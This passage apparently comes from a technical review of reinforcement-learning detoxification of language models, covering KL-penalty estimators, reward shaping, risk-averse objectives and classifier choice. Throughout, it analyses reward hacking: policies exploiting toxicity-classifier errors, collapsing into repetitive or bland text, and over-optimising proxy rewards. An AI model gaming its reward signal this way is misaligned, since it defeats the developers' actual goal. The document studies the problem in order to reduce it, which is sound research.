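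The target also limits β. At the optimum, the penalty β × KL cannot exceed the gain in reward, because otherwise the reference model would do better. If the reward is a score between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, so a KL of 18 nats requires β to be below 0.056. Faal and colleagues' reward was negative for toxic text and positive for harmless text, so its range may have been wider. They list neither the batch size nor the final β, so the strength of the penalty at the end of training is unknown.

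### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A program can apply the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. If the penalty is in the reward, the program subtracts the estimated KL of each sampled text from its score and uses the result in the policy gradient, without differentiating the estimate. Faal and colleagues do this, as does Hugging Face's PPO trainer. If the penalty is in the loss, the program differentiates it and adds the result to the gradient. Quark does this with the exact KL(π₀‖π).

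The choice matters when the program estimates the KL from samples. Three estimators are common. For a sampled token, with ℓ = ln(π/π₀),

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = π₀/π − 1 + ℓ.

k1 and k3 both give the correct KL(π‖π₀) when averaged over the policy's samples, but k2 generally does not. An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient, because changing the weights alters both the estimate for each text and how often the policy samples that text. Differentiating the formula alone captures only the first effect.

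The earlier two-word example, in which training cut the probability of "jerk" from 0.1 to 0.01, shows how large the errors can be. The table gives the average slope of each penalty with respect to the logit of "jerk". A penalty with a negative slope pulls the word back towards its original probability. The true KL(π‖π₀) has a slope of −0.024.

| Estimator | Place | Average slope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
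| k1 | Reward | −0.024 | Correct |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | No pull at all |
| k2 | Loss | −0.024 | Correct |
| k3 | Loss | −0.090 | Follows KL(π₀‖π) instead |
| k3 | Reward | +0.066 | Pushes the word further away |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) proves that k1 gives an unbiased gradient when placed in the reward, but that its gradient averages zero when placed in the loss, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that k3 in the loss yields the gradient of the forward KL, while k2 yields the gradient of the reverse KL, although its value is wrong. In the example, k2 averages 0.031 nats when the true KL is 0.071. A researcher could therefore train correctly with k2 but log less than half the true KL.

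*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* lists k1's gradient as biased, but the list concerns estimators placed in the loss, so it does not contradict *A Comedy of Estimators*. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also points out that k2 is exact only while the samples come from the current policy. After PPO's first update on a batch, k2 is biased too, though generally less than k1 or k3. To address this, the paper proposes k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

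Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that k3 gives a penalty of 6.70 when the policy samples "jerk", a word it now writes too rarely. The k3 penalty is positive for every departure from the reference model, so the policy gradient makes the word rarer still. Under k1, the policy instead receives a bonus of 2.30 for writing it. For small departures, k3 in the reward has almost no average effect, because its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two directions of KL, which nearly cancel.

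Hugging Face nevertheless writes in its documentation that k3 has lower variance than k1 and "appears to be a strictly better estimator". This claim is about measuring the KL, and even for that purpose it is not always true. In the example, k3 has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for k1, because the ratio π₀/π becomes large when the policy has suppressed a word. Detoxification deliberately suppresses words, so k1, the default, is the safer choice for it.

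Even k1 is noisy, since its standard deviation here is more than three times the KL it estimates. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce this noise in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. At each position, their estimator averages the log ratio over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. It remains unbiased, and they prove that its variance is never higher than the standard estimator's. They also derive a matching estimator for the gradient. When they trained a model to write text with a chosen sentiment, this estimator made training steadier and more often produced models with the highest reward available at their KL.

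### Why values of β cannot be compared

The experiments below use values of β from 0.01 to 2. Zhao and colleagues' figures come from the RePULSe experiments, whose reward models scored general answer quality.

| Experiment | β | What the penalty competes with | Form of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faal and colleagues, toxicity | 0.1 at first, then adaptive | Classifier output, negative for toxic text | k1 in the reward |
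| Hugging Face, PPO default | 0.05 | Any reward the user supplies | k1 in the reward |
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity | 0.4 | Raw classifier output | k1 for each token |
| Zhao and colleagues, smaller model | 0.2 | Reward model; below −5 counts as bad | In the reward |
| Zhao and colleagues, larger model | 2 | Reward model; below −7 counts as bad | In the reward |
| Lu and colleagues, toxicity | 0.05 | Log-probability of labelled samples | Exact, in the loss |
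| Lu and colleagues, repetition | 0.01 | Log-probability of labelled samples | Exact, in the loss |
| ALT, toxicity | 0.05 | Log-probability of labelled samples and entropy bonus | In the loss |

In the PPO experiments, the optimum depends on the reward divided by β. Multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves it unchanged, so β can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is known. In the three-continuation example, where the toxic text scores 0.1 and the ordinary one 0.9, β = 0.1 cut the odds of the toxic text by a factor of about 3,000. With the log-odds of the score as the reward, the gap in reward between the two texts is 4.4 instead of 0.8, and β = 0.4 restrains the model less despite being larger, cutting the odds by a factor of about 59,000.

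The length of the continuation also matters, because the score usually rates the whole text while the KL adds up over its tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 1 nat after 20 tokens and 5 nats after 100, so at the same β the longer text gets five times the penalty.

In Quark and ALT, β sets the balance between imitating labelled samples and staying near the reference model. The scores affect only the labels, so β is not weighed against the reward. Quark's β of 0.05 is therefore hardly comparable to the PPO default, even though the values are identical. A measured KL, reported with its direction and the length of the text, is a better indication than β of how strongly the model is held near the reference.

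### Over-optimisation and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the KL grows, using an instruction-following task rather than toxicity avoidance. Because human judgement is expensive, they used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the large model.

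The proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward rose, levelled off and eventually fell. With d as the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting point, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning roughly followed

gain = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the peak comes at a KL of about 55 nats, and by about 400 nats the whole gain has disappeared. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed a higher peak.

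Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty mainly stopped the policy from moving further along the same curve of gold reward against KL, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

If the finding applies to toxicity, the KL penalty would make the policy stop sooner without improving how it reduces toxicity. Faal and colleagues' unpenalised run might then have produced a fluent, less toxic model before it reached "cour cour cour". Finding that model would require checking the text during training with something other than the reward scorer, since its score may keep improving as the text gets worse. A penalty is more convenient because the policy can settle at a moderate KL without anyone choosing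 when to stop, but with a badly chosen β it will still end up too close to the original model or too far from it.

Two differences make the transfer uncertain. First, a toxicity score has an upper limit, unlike the scores of most reward models, so a policy that already scores close to 1 has little left to gain by exploiting the scorer's errors. Second, the gold reward measured the overall quality of an answer, whereas even a perfect toxicity scorer would not penalize some losses of quality, such as a detoxified model repeating a harmless sentence twenty times.

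### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training task does not use. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this in *RL's Razor*, again without a toxicity task. They fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on example answers, and measured how much its performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, even though it used no KL penalty.

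The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings. In the language models, it explained about 71%. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well.

The small experiment also separated the effect of the KL from that of the algorithm. Many labellings of the images counted as correct, so the researchers could find the correct labelling closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it trains on the model's own samples, which favours solutions close to the original model.

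If the relation holds for detoxification, researchers could estimate the damage to other abilities from the KL on their training prompts, without running many benchmarks. They would also have a reason to prefer the smallest KL that removes the toxic text, and to be wary of a controller that steers the KL towards 18 nats. Quark's penalty uses the same direction of KL, but Lu and colleagues report perplexity and diversity instead of the KL, so their ablation cannot test the prediction.

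Training a policy on its own samples evidently does not always protect it from collapse, because Faal and colleagues' PPO did this and still collapsed without a KL penalty. The form of the reward may explain why their result differs from that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who rewarded an answer only for being correct, so the policy earned no extra reward for producing one correct answer over another. A toxicity classifier gives slightly different scores even to harmless texts, and without a penalty nothing in the objective stops the policy from optimizing for those differences.

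## Experiments that change the form of the reward

A training program can turn the same toxicity score into many different rewards. It can use the score itself, its logarithm, or its change from one sentence to the next, and it can stop rewarding improvement above some level. These choices determine how strongly training favours one harmless text over another, and therefore how far the policy drifts after it stops producing insults.

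### Probability, logarithm and logit

Let p be the probability that a classifier assigns to the harmless label for a text. Three possible rewards are p, its logarithm ln p, and its log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), also called the logit. Hugging Face tried versions of all three and chose the raw logit of the "neutral" label because it made training smoother, but it published no figures for the alternatives. Readers therefore cannot tell how large the difference was, or whether the smoother runs produced better text.

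The three rewards grow by different amounts when p rises slightly. If p rises by 0.001 from 0.10, the probability reward grows by 0.001, the logarithm by 0.010 and the logit by 0.011. If p rises by the same amount from 0.99, the probability and the logarithm each grow by about 0.001 and the logit by about 0.1. Of these two improvements, the logarithm therefore gives more reward for making toxic text less toxic, while the logit gives more for making harmless text look even safer.

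In the three-continuation example, the toxic, ordinary and bland texts score 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, and the reference model writes them 20%, 79% and 1% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy for each reward, with β set separately for each so that the odds of the toxic text relative to the ordinary one always fall by a factor of about 81. The reward in the last row is the probability capped at 0.90.

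| Reward | β | Toxic | Ordinary | Bland | KL(policy‖reference), nats | Bland if β is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.18 | 0.3% | 97.7% | 2.0% | 0.21 | 3.3% |
| Logarithm | 0.5 | 0.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% | 0.21 | 1.8% |
| Logit | 1 | 0.3% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 0.38 | 60.5% |
| Probability, capped at 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 1.2% |

All four rewards remove toxic text equally well, but training on the logit produces several times as much bland text as training on the others. On the logit scale, the gap between ordinary and bland text is 2.4, more than half the gap of 4.4 between toxic and ordinary text. On the probability scale, the same gaps are 0.09 and 0.80. Because the logit has no upper limit, the reward keeps rising as text becomes blander, even after the toxicity is gone.

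This may also be why the logit trained more smoothly. The models that Hugging Face considered wrote mostly harmless text from the start, so most probabilities were close to 1 and a batch contained few differences to learn from. The logit spreads the scores of such texts further apart, which gives every batch a clearer signal. But much of that signal reflects differences among harmless texts, so a smooth reward curve is weak evidence of better detoxification.

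The logarithm's good result depends on which probability the program takes the log of. Hugging Face describes its second option as the log of the toxicity score. If the reward was −ln(1 − p), it has no upper limit as toxicity approaches zero, and in the example at β = 0.5 it raises the bland text to 56%. The raw "neutral" logit also differs slightly from the log-odds, the difference between the classifier's "neutral" and "toxic" logits. A policy can raise the "neutral" logit without changing the log-odds by finding text that raises both logits equally.

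*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) makes a general argument for using the logarithm. When the reward is the logit r, an improvement counts equally however good the text already is. The paper instead recommends ln σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). This equals ln p, so improvements add less reward as the text gets better.

### Caps and bounded rewards

A cap replaces p with min(p, c). In the example, a cap at 0.90 gives the ordinary and bland texts the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 79 to 1 at any β. With the same cap, a harmless sentence about a minority that the classifier misjudges and scores at 0.60 still earns less reward than a sentence that scores 0.90. A cap at 0.50 gives both the same reward, but it also leaves the policy with no incentive to reduce borderline text that scores just above 0.50.

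Evidence on bounded rewards comes mainly from training chatbots, where reward scores usually have no upper limit. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the small chat model Gemma2-2B with PPO and had a larger model compare its answers with those of the starting model. When they capped the reward or raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's score fell but the trained model won more comparisons.

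They then proposed PAR (Preference as Reward), which uses σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. The table shows win rates against the starting model, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training data. μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

| Reward | Formula | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
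| Unchanged | r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped | r, limited to μ ± s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln σ(r − r_ref), with a high reference value | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min–max | r rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers had an average length of 899. Clipping limits the reward at any given moment, but it failed, probably because the limits rise with the running mean as the policy improves. The log-sigmoid, which *Transforming and Combining Rewards* recommends for preference models, prevented total collapse, but the model trained with it ended slightly below the starting model.

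Bounding the reward may not explain all of PAR's success. Fu and colleagues kept the KL weight β at 0.005 while PAR and min–max compressed the reward to between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty became stronger relative to the reward. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so PAR at the start of training resembles the unchanged reward with β at least four times as large. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less.

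PAR would suit detoxification poorly if applied to a toxicity logit. Its reward changes fastest when a text scores close to the reference answer, and GPT-2's typical answer is already harmless. With the ordinary text as the reference, the toxic, ordinary and bland texts receive rewards of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.92. If β is again set so that training cuts the odds of the toxic text by a factor of 81, the bland text makes up 35% of the output, compared with 2% when the reward is the plain probability.

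### Rewards aimed at the worst outputs

Average reward lets many harmless texts make up for a few insults. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, instead maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR),

CVaR(R) = E[ R | R ≤ q ],

where q is the reward below which a fraction α of the texts fall. CVaR is thus the average reward of the worst α of outputs. In the example at α = 0.2, it is 0.10 for the reference model, whose worst 20% is exactly the toxic text, although the overall average is 0.74.

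A policy that writes only ordinary text has a CVaR of 0.90, and so does one that writes 20% ordinary and 80% bland text. The objective therefore doesn't reward partial drift towards blandness. Once training has removed the insults, however, the lowest-scoring texts left are harmless, so training may next remove sentences about minorities.

Chaudhary and colleagues score a batch of texts, keep only those with the lowest rewards and run PPO on them. They begin with the full batch, so that the policy also trains on good continuations, and gradually reduce the share they keep to α. Because they rank texts from all prompts together, the selection concentrates on difficult prompts.

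They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on harmless text, then compared the risk-averse method with ordinary PPO on the riskiest prompts in the test set. Their score is the raw output of a toxicity classifier with the sign reversed, so higher is better. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average over three runs was 2.56 for ordinary PPO (standard deviation 0.08) and 2.83 for the risk-averse method (standard deviation 0.05). If these averages are log-odds, they correspond to toxicity scores of roughly 0.07 and 0.06, so the improvement is consistent but small. The share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.96.

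Chaudhary and colleagues measured perplexity only in a related experiment, which trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. They ran each model on the same human-written reviews, so the perplexity measures how well the model still predicts human text, not how fluent its own output is. Perplexity was 39.6 before reinforcement learning, 44.3 after ordinary PPO and 47.4 after the risk-averse version. In nats per token, the rise was about 0.11 for ordinary PPO and 0.18 for the risk-averse version, so focusing on the worst texts increased this form of drift by about 60%. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the reward only from 1.74 to 1.76 and raised perplexity from 47.5 to 48.6.

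Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the selection of bad samples with a learned threshold η. Each text earns

u = η − max(η − G, 0)/α,

where G is its reward minus the KL penalty. Averaging u over the policy's texts and choosing the best η gives exactly the CVaR. With η = 0.9 and α = 0.2, and leaving out the KL penalty, the toxic text earns −3.1 and the ordinary and bland texts both earn 0.9. The method therefore works like a cap whose height the program learns for each prompt. But a text whose G is above η also earns the same whatever its KL penalty, so the penalty does not pull the policy back towards the reference model until G falls below the threshold.

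The same model also takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution without retraining. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and five random seeds. The table gives average toxicity among the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia | 0.460 | 0.400 |
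| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, α set to match the test | 0.105 | 0.083 |

Training on the worst tenth of texts instead of nearly all of them cut toxicity in the worst fifth by almost two-thirds, without raising it across the broader range. Toxicity was not rare in this test, though, because the original model's worst 20% was hardly more toxic than its worst 80%. The results are therefore little evidence about insults that appear once in 10,000 texts. Unlike RePULSe, neither method searches for such texts.

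The same classifier supplied both the reward and the toxicity figures. As a check, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model rate the outputs for safety. It rated their model safer than the original Pythia in more than 97% of comparisons and about as safe as models trained separately for each α. Safety ratings and toxicity scores do not measure fluency or variety, so these results do not show how much the learned threshold affects drift.

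### Rewards for each sentence

A score for the whole text arrives only after the last token. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, the program instead calls Perspective API after every sentence and pays

r(j) = T(j − 1) − T(j),

where T(j) is the toxicity score of the first j sentences together. A sentence thus has a negative reward if it makes the text more toxic and a positive one if it makes the text less so.

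Suppose a text has a toxicity score of 0.05 after a harmless first sentence and 0.65 after an insult in the second. If an empty text scores zero and each sentence's reward is the negative of the change in score, the rewards are −0.05 and −0.60, which add up to −0.65. A single reward at the end would be 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The two totals differ by 1 for every text because the intermediate scores cancel. Adding the same number to every text's reward changes neither which text is best nor the optimum under a KL penalty.

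The cancellation also prevents a policy from increasing its total reward by alternating insults and apologies, because only the final score counts towards the sum. If the program instead rewarded each sentence for its own harmlessness, the policy could get more reward by splitting the same text into more sentences.

Learning still differs because PPO must attribute a low reward to the tokens that caused it. Suppose the insult is token 20 of a 48-token text. With a reward only at the end and TRL's default λ of 0.95, the prediction error at the final token counts toward the insult's advantage with a weight of 0.95^28, or about 0.24. If the insult's sentence ends two tokens later, the error from the sentence reward has a weight of 0.90. A perfect value model would lower its prediction at token 20 in both cases, making the advantages identical, but a value model predicts poorly early in training.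 The value model in this experiment was also smaller than the policy because memory was limited.

The experiment used GPT-2 large and averaged the results over three runs. Toxicity is the maximum of four samples per prompt instead of 25.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
| PPO, one reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
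| PPO, a reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity almost twice as much as a single reward for the whole text and left perplexity close to its original value. The paper attributes this to sentence rewards showing the policy where the toxic content is. This would also account for the lower perplexity, since harmless sentences would less often be penalized for an insult elsewhere in the text. If both versions had used the same β and reached their optimum, they would have produced the same model, so the gap reflects the training process rather than the objective. Sentence rewards also require Perspective to score each text several times.

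### Rewards for each token

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, give every token its own reward. Their method, TOLE, uses

r = σ( P(t + 1) − P(t) ),

where P(t) is the probability that the first t tokens are non-toxic. A token that leaves P unchanged earns 0.50, and an insult that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.10 earns 0.31.

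TOLE adjusts each token's probability using only that token's reward, so training does not discourage a phrase that is harmless in itself but usually leads to an insult. The published formula also has no baseline, even though every reward is positive, so it shares the weakness of plain REINFORCE.

Li and colleagues also try to stop the policy from learning the classifier's minor preferences. They sort the rewards into intervals that contain equal numbers of tokens, then add random noise to each reward while keeping the reward within its interval. This preserves large differences between rewards but makes the order of similar ones partly random. The interval boundaries keep some of the information about scale that Quark's ranking discards.

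On the standard RealToxicityPrompts test with 25 samples, they obtained these results with GPT-2 large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 | 0.82 |
| Quark | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 | 0.81 |
| TOLE | 0.206 | 0.105 | 15.45 | 0.80 |

TOLE had the lowest toxicity and perplexity, but its output was slightly less varied. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of token rewards. Li and colleagues' own versions of PPO and Quark did worse than those of Lu and colleagues, who measured 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark. TOLE also left GPT-2 frozen and trained only a short learned prompt, whereas PPO and Quark appear to have updated the whole model.

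The experiments on controlling sentiment give better evidence because they changed one part of TOLE at a time. A version with one reward for the whole text learned much more slowly. Without the intervals and noise, accuracy and variety declined during training, which suggests that small differences in a classifier's output can lead a policy to produce less varied text.

### Combining several rewards

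A program can add rewards for fluency or variety to the toxicity reward, usually as a weighted sum. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) considers several ways to combine classifiers, including adding their logits or probabilities, converting uncertain outputs into clearer binary signals, and recalculating the weights for each text.

The scale matters even more when the reward combines two scorers than when it uses one. A fluent insult might score 0.10 for non-toxicity and 0.999 for fluency, while a clumsy but harmless sentence scores 0.90 and 0.60. Adding logits gives the insult the higher reward, 4.7 against 2.6. The harmless sentence gets the higher reward when probabilities are added (1.50 against 1.10) or when logarithms are added (−0.62 against −2.30). Extreme fluency can compensate for an insult only on the logit scale, because only there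 does the reward have no upper limit.

Researchers disagree about whether extra reward terms prevent exploitation. Li and colleagues suggest making the reward more complex if a policy learns to exploit a simple scorer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit and that dense rewards need particular care. For example, a fluency reward based on perplexity would favour repetitive loops, because their perplexity is very low. A reward for distinct n-grams would penalise the loops but not random words, so the two terms would have to balance each other.

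Li and colleagues found that fixed, equal weights can make rewards interfere with each other. They trained GPT-2 to write restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine and tense, and used a small network to set each classifier's weight at each token. This raised accuracy from 85% to 93% for cuisine and from 71% to 90% for tense, compared with a plain average of the rewards. Sentiment accuracy and variety hardly changed, and perplexity rose slightly, from 39.1 to 40.8.

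Another experiment in the sentiment task varied the weights of an entropy bonus and the KL penalty between 0 and 0.2. A higher KL weight made the text more fluent but slightly reduced accuracy. The entropy bonus slightly increased accuracy and variety but had less effect than the KL penalty.

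## Experiments that change the scorer

The scorer determines which texts get good toxicity scores, while the form of the reward determines how strongly a given score affects training. A more accurate scorer should leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, and a second scorer can help show whether an improvement is real. The clearest evidence that scorer quality matters is still the instruction-following study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which better reward models allowed quality to peak higher.

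### A classifier that also learns identity labels

Words such as "Muslim" and "gay" appear in many toxic comments, so a classifier can reduce its training error by treating these words as signs of toxicity. Faal and colleagues tried to weaken this shortcut by training their reward model on six tasks at once. One was to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and another was to classify the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were to identify which gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation a comment mentioned. Jigsaw's dataset has identity labels for 405,130 of its comments.

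The six tasks share one BERT network with 110 million parameters, and each has its own output layer. Training began with two passes through the data for the five harder tasks, followed by three passes for all six. During reinforcement learning, only the toxicity layer supplies the reward.

For comparison, Faal and colleagues trained a classifier on toxicity alone. In the table, precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

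| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.766 |
| Six tasks | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.894 |

For every 1,000 toxic comments, the toxicity-only classifier misses 289 and flags 144 harmless comments. The six-task classifier misses 99 and flags 114 harmless comments. Most of the improvement comes from catching more toxic comments, while false alarms fall by about a fifth.

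These figures do not show that the classifier became less biased, because the paper does not report the false-alarm rate for harmless comments about each group. Learning to recognise identities does not make a network ignore them when it scores toxicity, and could even make it easier for the network to treat them as signs of toxicity. The test is also easier than real use, because the toxic/non-toxic task leaves out comments that only a minority of raters called toxic.

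The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The comparison removed all five extra tasks together. Labels such as "insult" and "threat" come close to defining toxicity, so they may have helped more than the identity labels did. The shared network also received two more rounds of training.

Faal and colleagues compared the classifiers but did not train a policy on each, so their experiment cannot show whether the classifier's higher F1 made GPT-2 less toxic or less biased.

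F1 is a poor guide to this, because training a policy amplifies particular errors. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, a harmless sentence about a minority scores 0.60 and loses 95% of its probability relative to a similar sentence that scores 0.90. If a better classifier raised the lower score to 0.80, the loss would be 63%. F1 would not change, because both scores count as harmless. Conversely, a classifier could gain a lot in F1 by recognising insults that GPT-2 never writes.

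### Results by identity group

The policy trained on the six-task classifier gave these results on BOLD, the set of prompts about people and groups. Each pair of figures is for GPT-2 before and after PPO, with toxicity measured over 20 continuations per prompt.

| Prompts about | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 → 0.223 | 0.525 → 0.022 | 71.2 → 77.7 |
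| Men | 0.493 → 0.215 | 0.434 → 0.020 | 73.5 → 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.462 → 0.214 | 0.374 → 0.018 | 83.6 → 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.499 → 0.220 | 0.447 → 0.018 | 83.4 → 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.455 → 0.220 | 0.375 → 0.034 | 81.4 → 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.505 → 0.233 | 0.430 → 0.020 | 81.1 → 74.2 |
| Religion | 0.493 → 0.243 | 0.453 → 0.020 | 71.2 → 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group. The gap between the highest and lowest expected maximum toxicity narrowed from 0.070 before training to 0.029 afterwards. The relative gap hardly changed, with the highest figure 15% above the lowest before training and 14% above it afterwards. Training would narrow the absolute gap in this way if it reduced toxicity by about the same proportion in every group, so the narrowing is weak evidence that the identity labels removed any bias.

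Small differences in the toxicity probabilities also mean little. All the published probabilities for Latino Americans, including those for the rival methods, are multiples of 0.01, which suggests there were about 100 prompts. A value of 0.020 would then represent two prompts.

The rise in perplexity on religion prompts is the main sign of damage. GPT-2's figure there may be a copying error, but the results for DAPT (further pretraining on non-toxic text) suggest that the rise is real. In the other six groups, DAPT's perplexity was 3% to 13% higher than GPT-2's. If DAPT's perplexity of 77.28 on religion was also higher by that much, GPT-2's true figure would be between about 68 and 75, and PPO would still have raised perplexity by at least a quarter.

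One possible cause is that the classifier gave poor scores to ordinary religious text, so the policy learned to write about religion in unusual ways. The identity labels were meant to prevent this. Alternatively, a few broken continuations may have raised the average. The religion row has only 639 prompts across seven belief groups, including atheism, compared with 7,657 for race. Training a policy on the toxicity-only classifier would have shown whether the identity labels made the problem better or worse.

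### What a second classifier can detect

Testing a fine-tuned model with a second classifier can detect exploitation of the training scorer's errors that a test with the training scorer cannot, to the extent that the two classifiers make different errors.

The formula for the optimal policy makes this precise. When the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, training changes the average of any quantity z by about

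cov(z, r)/β,

where cov is the covariance between z and the reward r over the reference model's texts. Write the training score as V + e₁ and the second classifier's score as V + e₂, where V is the text's true harmlessness and e₁ and e₂ are errors unrelated to V. Training then produces these average gains:

- training score: ( var(V) + var(e₁) )/β
- true harmlessness: var(V)/β
- second classifier's score: ( var(V) + cov(e₁, e₂) )/β

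The training score overstates the true gain by var(e₁)/β. If the two classifiers' errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, the second classifier's score overstates the gain by ρ times that amount. The second score therefore gives the true gain when ρ is 0, removes half of the overstatement when ρ is 0.5, and provides no check when ρ is 1.

A second classifier may share many of the first one's errors. Faal and colleagues trained their reward model on comments labelled by Jigsaw, then tested the policy with Perspective API, which Jigsaw also makes. The raters probably used similar definitions of toxicity, so the large drop in Perspective's score is good evidence that the policy didn't just exploit errors peculiar to the reward model, but weaker evidence that it didn't exploit biases in Jigsaw's labels. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* separates the two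 classifiers even less. It steers GPT-2 with a classifier trained to imitate Perspective's scores, then evaluates the output with Perspective.

*Let the Models Respond* (2023) separates the training scorer from the evaluation scorer more clearly. It trained two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, against a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier and used Perspective to score their continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. The scorers come from different companies and measure different things. A policy that stopped attacking protected groups but still swore at individuals could score well on the hate-speech classifier and badly on Perspective.

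Researchers can also use a second classifier to check whether a ranking of methods depends on the scorer. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* repeated its Perspective evaluation with an open-weight classifier, because Perspective's scores can change over time, and found the same relative results. That paper steers a model during generation instead of fine-tuning it, so the model had no long training run in which to learn one scorer's errors.

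### RL-IF and Dr. Post-Training

The two 2026 papers that reused Hugging Face's detoxification recipe on GPT-Neo 2.7B also used a second classifier. In *RL-IF*, Liu and colleagues took the reward from a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier and tested the policy with another classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, to guard against reward exploitation. *Dr. Post-Training* used the same two classifiers.

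Both papers apply the test classifier to English text, which is strange because it was almost certainly trained on Danish comments. The language code "da" stands for Danish, and Liu and colleagues cite the classifier's source as DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish natural language processing according to the cited paper's title.

Its errors probably have little in common with those of the English RoBERTa classifier, as a check requires, but it may also be poor at detecting English toxicity. It can probably recognise swear words that Danes borrow from English, but it may miss insults made of ordinary English words. In the formula above, such a classifier measures aV + e₂ with a small value of a, so the measured gain shrinks to a·var(V)/β. It could also react to features such as capital letters or exclamation marks, which training might change for reasons unrelated to toxicity. A fall in its score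 is consistent with less toxic text, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to how much difference an English reader would notice.

If Hugging Face used this classifier for its own tests, as the shared recipe suggests, the same doubt applies to its results, including the halving of toxicity for GPT-Neo 2.7B.

Liu and colleagues also used different prompts for training and testing. They trained the policy on openings of 10 to 15 tokens from RealToxicityPrompts, then tested it by having it write 30-token continuations of 200 toxic Wikipedia comments, each up to 2,000 characters long. RINSE, their sample filter, gave lower test toxicity than ordinary PPO through most of training. Each step took about 1.5 times as long with RINSE, but the more than threefold speed-up reported earlier already accounts for this.

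They also compared text quality at equal toxicity, using perplexity under GPT-2 large. The baseline is presumably ordinary PPO, and the ranges are standard errors over three runs.

| Measure | RINSE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity | 43.4 ± 2.6 | 50.5 ± 5.3 |
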